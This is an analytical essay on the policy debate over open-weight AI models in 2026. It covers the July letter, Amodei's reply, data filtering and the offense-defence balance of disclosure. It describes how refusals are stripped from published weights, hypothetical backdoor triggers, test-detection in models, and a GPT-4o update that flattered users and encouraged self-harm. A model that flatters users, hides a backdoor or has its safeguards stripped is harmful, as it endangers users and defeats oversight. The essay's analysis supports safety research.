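The estimate leaves out operating systems, according to The Decoder's *Study*, so it excludes Linux. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) criticises methods based on lines of code for ignoring maintenance and non-technical work. These gaps make the figure too low. But the calculation also subtracts nothing for the damage that flaws in shared code cause.

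The study found that some 3,000 people, about 5% of the developers, created 96% of the value to users. This concentration may matter more than the total value, because much of the world's software depends on a small group of people who could burn out, change jobs or give the wrong person access to the code.

### Research that needs the weights

Publishing weights saves companies money in the same way, because a company that downloads a model doesn't have to pay to train one. It also makes some research possible. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* sorts studies by the access they require. A closed model is enough to show that some AI system can do a task at least once, or to generate ideas that researchers can check by other means.

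Most other research runs into trouble with closed models. A company can change one without telling anyone. On one test of whether a number is prime, scores differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. OpenAI has since withdrawn some of those versions, so nobody can repeat the experiments. Researchers also can't tell whether an answer comes from the model itself or from the hidden processing around it. A service that returns only text hides the probabilities the model gave to other answers. In a medical study, these would help to show how confident the model was in a diagnosis. Asking the model for its confidence is a poor substitute, because it has no direct access to those probabilities.

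With the weights on their own machines, researchers can keep using the same version of a model, run it without the surrounding software and read the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. They can also do mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network as it produces an answer, which outsiders cannot do at all with a closed model. A safety researcher might look for an internal signal that a model has detected a test, suppress the signal, and see whether the model then behaves worse. Safety researchers can also train a harmful behaviour into a model to find out whether a detection method catches it, or check how much extra training it takes to remove a model's safeguards.

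Staff at companies with closed models can do all this too, but outsiders cannot check their results or choose different questions to study. Fully open models like Apertus matter to science because researchers sometimes need more than the weights. For example, they need the training data to learn whether a bias came from it.

A limit on releasing weights would thus hinder safety research as well as cost money. How much it hinders that research depends on which models it covers. Researchers can develop many interpretability methods on older or smaller models, but they cannot study a dangerous behaviour in a model too weak to show it.

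### Kimi K3 and the plans to restrict Chinese models

These arguments became urgent on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot opened its Kimi K3 service. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, scored near the top of industry benchmarks, and costs far less than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

Within days, parts of the Trump administration were reviving plans that other officials had killed the year before, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). One was to put Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would in effect bar Americans from accessing their models without a licence. Another would have made American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials had also drafted supply-chain rules and considered a public warning.

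The White House also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, which means training another model on Fable's outputs. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to President Trump, defended ordinary distillation but condemned covert copying on an industrial scale.

No general ban followed. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, although Congress was considering bills to keep Chinese models out of federal agencies and defence work. In November two House committees recommended a similar exclusion and a national programme to build American open-weight models, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). So even these critics objected to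 the models' origin and wanted more open weights from the United States.

### The argument of the July letter

On 24 July, while a ban still seemed possible, Nvidia published an open letter with 25 signatories, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft had organised it, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, and by 2 August it had 235 corporate signatories. The letter compares the choice over AI with the one software companies faced in the 1980s. Its argument has three premises:

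1. Openness made software cheaper and safer.
2. Model weights resemble source code in the ways that produced those benefits.
3. Open weights carry real risks, but more openness deals with them better than prohibition would.

The signatories conclude that the government should avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and give startups and researchers more computing power and shared data. They concede that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that modified copies are hard to trace.

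### Did openness make software safer?

The first premise combines a claim about cost with one about safety. Openness clearly made software cheaper, whether or not one accepts the $8.8 trillion figure. The safety claim assumes that when anyone can read the code, somebody will notice the mistakes.

Log4Shell, a flaw in the free library Log4j, is a well-known counterexample. Java programs use Log4j to record events such as failed logins. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a feature that let a recorded message trigger a lookup on another computer. An attacker could type a short line of text into a login box, and a server that recorded the line might fetch and run the attacker's program. The code was public for eight years before an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw in November 2021.

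The maintainers issued a fix within weeks, but companies had to find out which of their products contained Log4j before they could apply it. Hoffmann cites an industry count of 526 open-source components in the average application. The US Cyber Safety Review Board predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies might stay in use for a decade or longer.

In the XZ case, the attacker joined the project. XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent over two years sending its overworked maintainer helpful contributions and gained the authority to publish releases. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions with a hidden way into other people's servers. The harmful code was in files that looked like test data, and a script that activated it was in the releases but not in the public repository, where reviewers would normally look. Andres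 Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the attack in March 2024 because remote logins on his test machine were taking half a second too long.

Freund's discovery also supports the letter's position. He could trace the delay to its cause because he could examine the software, and the warning came before most Linux users had installed the compromised versions. Closed software has no better record. In 2020 attackers put a back door in a closed network-management product from SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers downloaded it. Public code lets people look for flaws, but finding them still requires someone with the skill and time to look.

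### How far weights resemble source code

The second premise is the weakest. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likens open-weight models to proprietary desktop software, which people can install and run without seeing the source code. In its comparison, only fully open models correspond to open-source software. The analogy between open-weight models and proprietary software is imperfect, because outsiders can retrain an open-weight model much more easily than they can alter a proprietary program.

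| | Open-source program | Proprietary desktop program | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders read how it works? | Yes | Only with great effort | Only in part, through interpretability research |
| Can outsiders change it? | Yes | Rarely | Yes, by further training |
| Can outsiders rebuild it? | Yes, often on one computer | No | No, without the data, the training code and a great deal of money |
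| Can outsiders send back a repair? | Yes, line by line | No | Seldom |

The most important difference for safety is that people can't read a model's weights the way they read source code. A programmer who studies Log4j can find the lines that perform the lookup. A model has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together. If a developer had trained a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appeared, a reviewer could look at every weight without finding the phrase. Having the weights helps researchers test the model on many inputs and study its internal activity, but they have to infer from the results how it will behave.

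Open-source software and AI models are also repaired differently. A programmer who finds a mistake in Linux can send the maintainers a correction, and everyone who installs the next version benefits. Someone who finds a harmful tendency in a model can retrain a private copy or report the problem to the developer, but developers have no reliable way to combine thousands of separately retrained copies into one better model.

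A repaired model also does not replace the copies people already have. The same is partly true of software, as Log4j showed, but most companies want to install a security patch because the flaw endangers them. If a model's flaw is that it helps criminals, they have good reason to keep the old version. They can also remove the safeguards from a newer one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report on Chinese models, says this costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

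Finally, few people can afford to build a leading model from scratch. Torvalds began Linux on a home computer, but nobody can train such a model on one. Users of open weights therefore depend on a few companies to keep publishing new ones, much as universities once depended on AT&T. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences for Chinese models already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Stallman's licence protected Linux users from such a change, but there is no ready equivalent for weights. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) argues that open-source licences cover the code that defines a model's structure, while the weights are data and need a different kind of licence.

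The analogy is much stronger for cost and control. Airbnb runs its own versions of a Chinese model on servers in the United States, and uses one to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the developers anything, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Spending figures therefore understate the use of open weights, as they do for open-source software. A company with its own copy can also keep using it when the developer raises prices or shuts down a service.

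### Openness against prohibition

For the third premise, the letter's signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of similar ability. They add that closed models can also fail or leak, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

Avoiding single points of failure is a good argument for open weights. If most hospitals rent their AI from the same two companies, one outage can stop work in all of them, and open weights give a hospital something to fall back on. The risk of leaks is a less convincing argument. Thieves who steal a closed model's weights can run it without its safeguards, but publishing the weights lets anyone do the same, so the risk of theft is a better reason to guard weights than to release them.

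Whether defenders gain more than attackers from equal access is a factual question, and the answer may differ between cyberattacks and biology, and from one model to another. In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking skills and judged them well below those of other frontier models, Axios reports. By September an American developer had found that a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. A general claim that openness is safer has to hold for both Chinese models, and the July test is evidence only about Kimi K3.

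The premise also compares openness with outright prohibition, the alternative that is easiest to argue against. Governments could instead require tests before release, or developers could let defenders use a model before the public does.

### Amodei's reply and the interests on both sides

Anthropic had not signed the letter, and on 27 July it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He also agreed that governments should deal with improper distillation through targeted legal and commercial measures.

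Amodei objects that a ban would miss the threats he worries about. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for conquest or repression, which it could do without publishing any weights. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may make this more likely, because developers can hardly monitor how the weights are used or withdraw them. But forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

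He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

Amodei instead proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He wrote that the tests would have to be global, and he thought China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

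The same test would be harder for open-weight models to pass than for closed ones. A company with a closed model can pass by adding a filter to its service, while an open-weight model has to pass without one, as in DeepSeek's release tests. A strict enough standard would therefore prohibit the most capable open-weight models even if no law named them. This may be justified if the danger is real, but part of the dispute over a ban would then become a dispute over how strict the test should be. The White House's framework, by contrast, covers only cooperation before release and explicitly excludes released open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

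Both sides had money at stake. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026), none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model of its own, and all the model developers among them already published weights. Nvidia gains when many companies run models on their own machines, because these companies, unlike the largest cloud providers, don't design chips they could use instead of Nvidia's. Zhou reports that Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, another signatory.

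Anthropic sells closed models and competed with Kimi K3, a cheap model that the White House said Moonshot had copied from Anthropic's work. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. Two of his three measures, the limits on chips and on distillation, would also hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

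Commercial interest does not explain everyone's position, though. Google and OpenAI, which both sell closed models, signed the letter a few days late, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic, which had perhaps the most to gain from a ban on Kimi K3, publicly opposed one.

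## Why a release cannot be recalled and a restriction leaks

The signatories of the July 2026 letter admitted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A mistaken release is therefore permanent, which is a reason to be slow to publish. But withholding a model mostly just delays access to its abilities, because competitors tend to match them within months, and some of them publish their models.

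### What a developer gives up on release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published that August. People were soon downloading it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If it had had a similar fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering it, but every existing copy would have kept working.

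The developer also cannot monitor what people do with their copies. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for indirect signs, such as misuse of similar hosted models, but accept that these do not fully make up for the lack of direct monitoring. Some developers hide a signature, or watermark, in a model's output or weights to recognise copies. Casper and colleagues report that routine changes, such as compressing a model to fit a smaller computer, can make current watermarks undetectable.

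Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, and once one person publishes the result, everyone else can download it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, points to thousands of such variants on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that retraining a model on harmless data for an ordinary business purpose may also weaken its safeguards unintentionally. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. Kimi K3 complied without resistance when British and American government testers asked it to help with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder.

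The clearest harm so far comes from image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The developers cannot withdraw these models.

A release also gives away abilities that nobody has found yet. Casper and colleagues note that a little extra training, or more time to reason, can raise a model well above its advertised level. A developer's pre-release tests show what the model can do with the methods available at the time, but people will still be using the weights when better methods arrive.

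The size of the largest open models offers some protection against misuse. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill ten chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. This protection weakens as chips improve and developers fit the same abilities into smaller models.

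### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Because refusals are so easy to remove, researchers have tried to make sure that the model has no dangerous knowledge to reveal. One approach, called unlearning, tries to erase a subject from a finished model. Casper and colleagues report that in independent tests, the best methods withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one small adjustment of the model's weights.

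O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed the material before training instead. They searched a large collection of documents for terms common in texts on dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main collection. A milder version had a small language model review some of the rejected documents and restore the harmless ones. This review used less than 1% as much computing power as training. They then trained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data.

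The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary one on harmless exam questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and about as well on unrelated subjects. They still resisted retraining after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what defences added after training had withstood.

The filtered models still answered questions well on material they had never learned when they were given a scientific abstract containing the answer. A second defence, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, prevented this, but no defence withstood retraining and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right abstract could often just read it. A model that knows the subject might be better at finding the right abstract, as a human expert would be, but Casper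 and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens from training data, so they could remove a bad passage without discarding the rest of a useful article. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model handled medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger than these.

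The protection looks much weaker when measured by the dollar cost of undoing it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn patterns in protein sequences much as a language model learns patterns in text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at viral proteins but left them about as good at others. Further training on the missing sequences then restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost about $80 in chip time. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

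These results are compatible. The factor of 7,000 measures how little a model learns about a subject without the data, and $80 is the cost of teaching it the subject once somebody supplies them. Filtering should therefore work best against people who cannot assemble the data or don't know how to train a model, two obstacles that Maiwald and colleagues mention. It will not stop a competent laboratory that has the data.

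Filtering also requires a developer to train two models if it wants to offer virology knowledge to vetted laboratories and withhold it from everyone else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM that aims to produce both from one training run. GRAM gives the network a small extra module for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared part of the network learns from only some of it. The developer deletes the virology module before publishing the weights.

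The researchers tested GRAM on a model with 800 million parameters and four removable subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting GRAM's modules worked about as well as filtering the training data, and producing five versions of the model took a fifth as much training. GRAM did better than filtering when only half of the training texts had labels, as might happen in practice. The filtered models were then as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, while the GRAM model was only as good as one 60% of the way through.

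The simulated attack was mild, though, using about half a million tokens of retraining compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls it preliminary in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. The company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. Larger models lost more of their ability in the removed subjects, relative to ordinary models of the same size. But Anthropic adds on its research blog that they were still better at those subjects than smaller models, and it is a model's absolute ability that would help a criminal.

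Filtering and GRAM both work only for subjects that the published model can do without. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to limit broad fields of knowledge better than narrow behaviours. Most users would not need a model to know the biology of dangerous viruses, but the ability to find software flaws is much harder to remove, because a model that cannot recognise unsafe code is also a worse programmer. Roland and colleagues concede that perhaps no method can cleanly separate such overlapping abilities.

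This is one of 16 open problems that Casper and colleagues list. Another is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will emerge from which data, so a model might learn something dangerous from texts that all look harmless. There is also no standard way to test a model after tampering. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. The documentation for six mentioned choosing training data for safety. Only gpt-oss came with tests of deliberately tampered versions, and none mentioned training to resist tampering or releasing the model in stages. Companies may have taken steps they did not document, and practice has changed since then. According to Tse and colleagues, the Chinese company Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, let vetted security partners examine its model GLM-5.3 before it published the weights.

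### How a restricted ability spreads

Others can use the published ideas behind a model even when its developer withholds the weights. In August 2019, two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full GPT-2, which OpenAI had described in a paper but was still withholding. They adapted another research group's code and estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing.

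Keeping the method secret helps only for a while. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, but disclosed little about the training. The following January, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which had similar scores, and a paper on how it had trained the model. By releasing o1, OpenAI had shown its competitors that the approach worked, which is valuable to know before spending money on it.

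A model's abilities can leak through the service that sells access to it, because others can train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. The developer cannot keep those answers secret because they are what it sells, though it can look for accounts that ask suspiciously many questions. In his July reply for Anthropic, Amodei gave no measurements but wrote that distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch. He thought it could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it.

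A distilled model may not pick up all of the original's skills. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models at exploiting software flaws. This is a conjecture, but it would make sense if ordinary customers seldom see closed models use such skills. A model that its developer offers only to a few vetted customers should be harder to distil in any case. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes expanding distillation by having the leading closed companies sell American open-weight developers the right to do it.

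### Measuring the lag between open and closed models

The usual measure of the lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and the release of an open model that matches it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal web page, gives the example of Z.AI's earlier model GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a general index in June 2026, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60. The lag therefore measures how old the matched model is, so it can be short even when the difference in ability is large, if the best closed models are improving quickly.

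In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of how much open models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. It thought the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in the attack as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI concluded that the leading open models were four to seven months behind.

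Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the lag in general ability by combining many benchmarks into one index. It published an earlier version of this estimate in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives a figure for hacking, which is the newest of the figures below.

| Ability and source | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General, Epoch AI | Leading models as of October 2025 | 3 months on average |
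| General, Epoch AI | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Hacking, AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The figures don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed, while Epoch AI found that the lag in general ability had widened slightly. The two organisations used different tests for hacking, so the October result doesn't show that open models have fallen back since July.

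All these estimates cover only abilities that an open model has already matched. AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would repeat the large jump in hacking skill that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Judging by the September test of a newer Zhipu model, open models took about five months to catch up at building complete attacks.

Open models are further behind the best existing system than the dates suggest, because closed companies have stronger models that they have not released. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Its simulated networks also had no defenders watching for intruders. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but judged it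 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

A lower price can make up for some of the difference in capability. One attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model is weaker, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the same money.

### How long a restriction lasts

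Suppose that a leading developer spends $300 million to train a model with some dangerous ability, and that a smaller one has $10 million, a thirtieth as much. Suppose also, for illustration, that the cost of training such a model falls to a third of its previous level each year as chips and methods improve. The cost is $100 million after one year, $33 million after two and $11 million after three. The smaller developer can afford it after about 3.1 years (log 30 ÷ log 3).

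The wait depends heavily on the assumptions. It is 4.9 years if the cost only halves each year, but 1.9 years if the cost falls to a third each year and the smaller developer's budget also doubles each year.

Distillation shortens the wait by lowering the starting cost. If copying the leader's answers makes training ten times cheaper, the smaller developer needs $30 million instead of $300 million and can afford it after one year. Assuming costs fall threefold each year, every additional threefold saving shortens the wait by a year, whether it comes from distillation, a published paper or a leaked trick.

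The measured lags are four to seven months, much shorter than 3.1 years. In that time, costs that fall threefold a year would drop by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.9. Either the developers of open models have far more than a thirtieth of the leaders' budgets, or they have avoided most of the cost through distillation and borrowed ideas.

One case in Epoch AI's data suggests a large reduction in training computation. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, scored 147 on the general index in July 2025. Six and a half months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about one eighty-sixth of the estimated training computation. If the computation needed fell threefold each year, a reduction of that size would take four years. Epoch AI labels the estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. By another speculative estimate, OpenAI's GPT-5 used roughly an eighth of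 Grok 4's computation and scored higher a month after it.

### What a delay is worth

AISI regards the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Suppose a restriction keeps a flaw-finding model away from criminals for six months, and defenders use it to repair a tenth of the remaining serious flaws each month. When criminals get a similar model, about 53% of the flaws are left. If the defenders do nothing, all the flaws are left, and the same attacks happen six months later. The restriction still spares people six months of attacks, but it does nothing for them afterwards.

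A restriction wastes most of the delay it creates if defenders can't use the model either, or if software companies find and fix their flaws but their customers don't install the fixes, as many didn't with Log4j. A few months may also be too short for biological defences, which Amodei expects to take years. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which might be quicker to introduce than a new vaccine.

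The lag also limits how much harm a release adds. If a competitor would have published an equally capable model five months later, a developer that publishes now brings the harm forward by five months and gives defenders five fewer months to prepare. The release is permanent, but the competitor's would have been too. This argument depends on an accurate forecast about the competitor, who may need the first developer's weights to catch up. It is also easy to abuse, since any developer can claim that another would soon have released a similar model.

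### Computing hardware as a control point

Papers, weights and answers cost almost nothing to copy, but advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, which makes hardware the most practical place to restrict who can build one. Amodei calls chip controls the most direct way to keep authoritarian governments from overtaking the United States, because China makes few advanced chips of its own. According to Hedlin, the United States already has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity.

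Smuggling and distillation both limit what export controls can do. Amodei himself calls smuggling rampant, and distillation lets a developer with few chips build a better model than its hardware would otherwise allow. Export controls may have kept Chinese developers from taking the lead, but those developers are not far behind. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that leading Chinese open-weight models used less than a tenth of the computation used for GPT-5, yet the average lag in general ability is only about four months.

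Chip controls also become less effective at restricting any particular ability over time. If the computing power needed falls threefold a year, a model that takes 30,000 chips to train today will take 1,000 in about 3.1 years. Inspectors who could easily find a cluster of 30,000 chips might miss one of 1,000. A government can keep using the same rule to slow developers of the most capable models, but not to keep older abilities rare.

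Chip controls can do little about tampering once a developer publishes a model's weights, because retraining an ordinary open-weight model takes very little hardware. Maiwald and colleagues undid their filter on the largest protein model with the equivalent of 12 to 20 hours on a single chip. Casper and colleagues discuss models that run only on approved, secure hardware, but they doubt this would be practical outside niche uses, and such a model would not be open-weight in the usual sense.

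## Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more

A published paper or model reaches people who want to prevent harm as well as people who want to cause it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out the conditions that determine which group gains more. They wrote during the argument over GPT-2's release, when both sides borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped replicate GPT-2, objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before going public, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

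Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons from software would carry over to AI. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out benefits of publishing such as economic growth and scientific progress. A paper could therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

### What attackers gain

Publication matters less if attackers would have gained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging this by the most capable attackers alone. A government that spreads disinformation may employ people who could build a text generator on their own, but most scammers don't have such people. Even a group skilled enough to rebuild a model from a paper might never have thought of the idea without reading it.

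Researchers often justify publishing by arguing that someone else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept this as a reason, because a field in which everyone expects others to publish will end up publishing everything. They ask researchers instead to consider which decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule makes sense where researchers can agree on restraint, but it is less helpful to a developer who knows that a foreign competitor is about to publish a similar model.

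Disclosure helps attackers only if they can use what they read. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and further expertise. Defensive research can help attackers too, for example if a description of a detection system shows them how to avoid it.

Publication therefore makes the most difference to people skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone." The zone is wide if only a few scientists could have made the discovery, or if a beginner can run the finished attack program. An AI release may help several such groups at once. The idea in the paper helps strong laboratories that had missed it, the code helps weaker programmers, and the model weights help people who could not afford the training.

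### What defenders gain

Defenders likewise gain little from information they already had, such as a warning about an obvious danger, but news of one hidden flaw among thousands is valuable to them. Large technology companies may also be the most likely to make a discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Facebook, which has to deal with fake posts and employs many AI researchers.

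A publication may also prompt more people to work on a defence, but this helps only if one exists and somebody puts it in place. A defence may not exist if the weakness is part of how the system works rather than superficial. The owner of a website can change its code for every visitor at once, but a defence that requires millions of people to replace their locks or change their habits may never spread.

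Software does unusually well on these counts, and its flaws are also easier to find than most scientific discoveries, so attackers may well find them without help. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast it with other fields:

| Published knowledge | Is there a good defence? | How would the defence spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Usually a patch, often within weeks | By automatic update, or at once on a website |
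| A weakness in master-key locks | Only giving up master keys | Building by building |
| How to make a new virus | Sometimes a vaccine, though HIV still has none | By vaccinating whole populations |
| How to enrich uranium | Nothing adequate against a nuclear bomb | It cannot |
| How to imitate a voice | Detection software, or not trusting familiar voices | By monitoring calls, or changing everyone's habits |

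The lock example comes from 2003, when the computer-security researcher Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, though publishing such findings was normal in Blaze's field. In the uranium example, knowledge useful for attack may be worthless for defence, since a drawing of a centrifuge would have helped a country build a bomb in the 1960s but would not have helped its neighbour build a better bunker.

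Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse often resembled the last row of the table. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Detection is only a partial answer. The developers of Grover, a research model that writes fake news, found that after their detector had filtered Grover's articles, the rest were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

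Their examples were mostly systems that imitate people. Models that find software flaws weaken their conclusion, because they bring AI misuse back to software security, where defence works best. But publishing such a model is different from publishing a flaw, because a patch ends the danger from one flaw, while the model can keep finding new ones for both attackers and defenders. The balance then depends on whether defenders can repair each flaw faster than attackers can use it.

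### Coordinated disclosure and the race to patch

In the 1990s many security researchers published flaws immediately, because companies tended to ignore private reports. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the software's maker privately and sets a date for publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives makers 90 days. If a patch comes out in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that people have time to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days. The delay keeps the flaw from other attackers, and the deadline stops the maker from putting off the repair indefinitely.

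Issuing the patch also gives attackers information, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out what was wrong. This puts anyone who has not installed the patch in more danger. Google's Mandiant security unit estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly patched flaw in 2018 and 2019, but five days in 2023.

On 29 November 2025, researcher Lachlan Davidson privately reported a serious flaw in React, a free software library that many websites use. The maintainers published a patch on 3 December. Within hours, Amazon's security staff saw groups they linked to China trying to exploit the flaw. Some of these attackers were using public attack code that didn't work, so they knew about the flaw but didn't fully understand it.

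Automatic updates can protect a browser within days, but a hospital may have to test a patch before installing it, or may own equipment whose maker no longer issues patches. Since 2025 Project Zero has tried to address part of this problem by announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the disclosure deadline expires. Companies that build on the product can then prepare for the patch, while attackers learn only which product to examine.

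AI models that turn flaws into working attacks will probably further shorten the time defenders have to patch software after a flaw is disclosed. These models can also help programmers write patches, but organizations such as hospitals still have to install them.

### GLM-5.3 as a test case

In April 2026 Anthropic tried something like coordinated disclosure for a whole model, giving selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic staff.

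Z.ai gave defenders a much shorter head start with GLM-5.3 that August. Its vetted security partners had the model for two weeks before Z.ai published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The journalists Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for such a delay.

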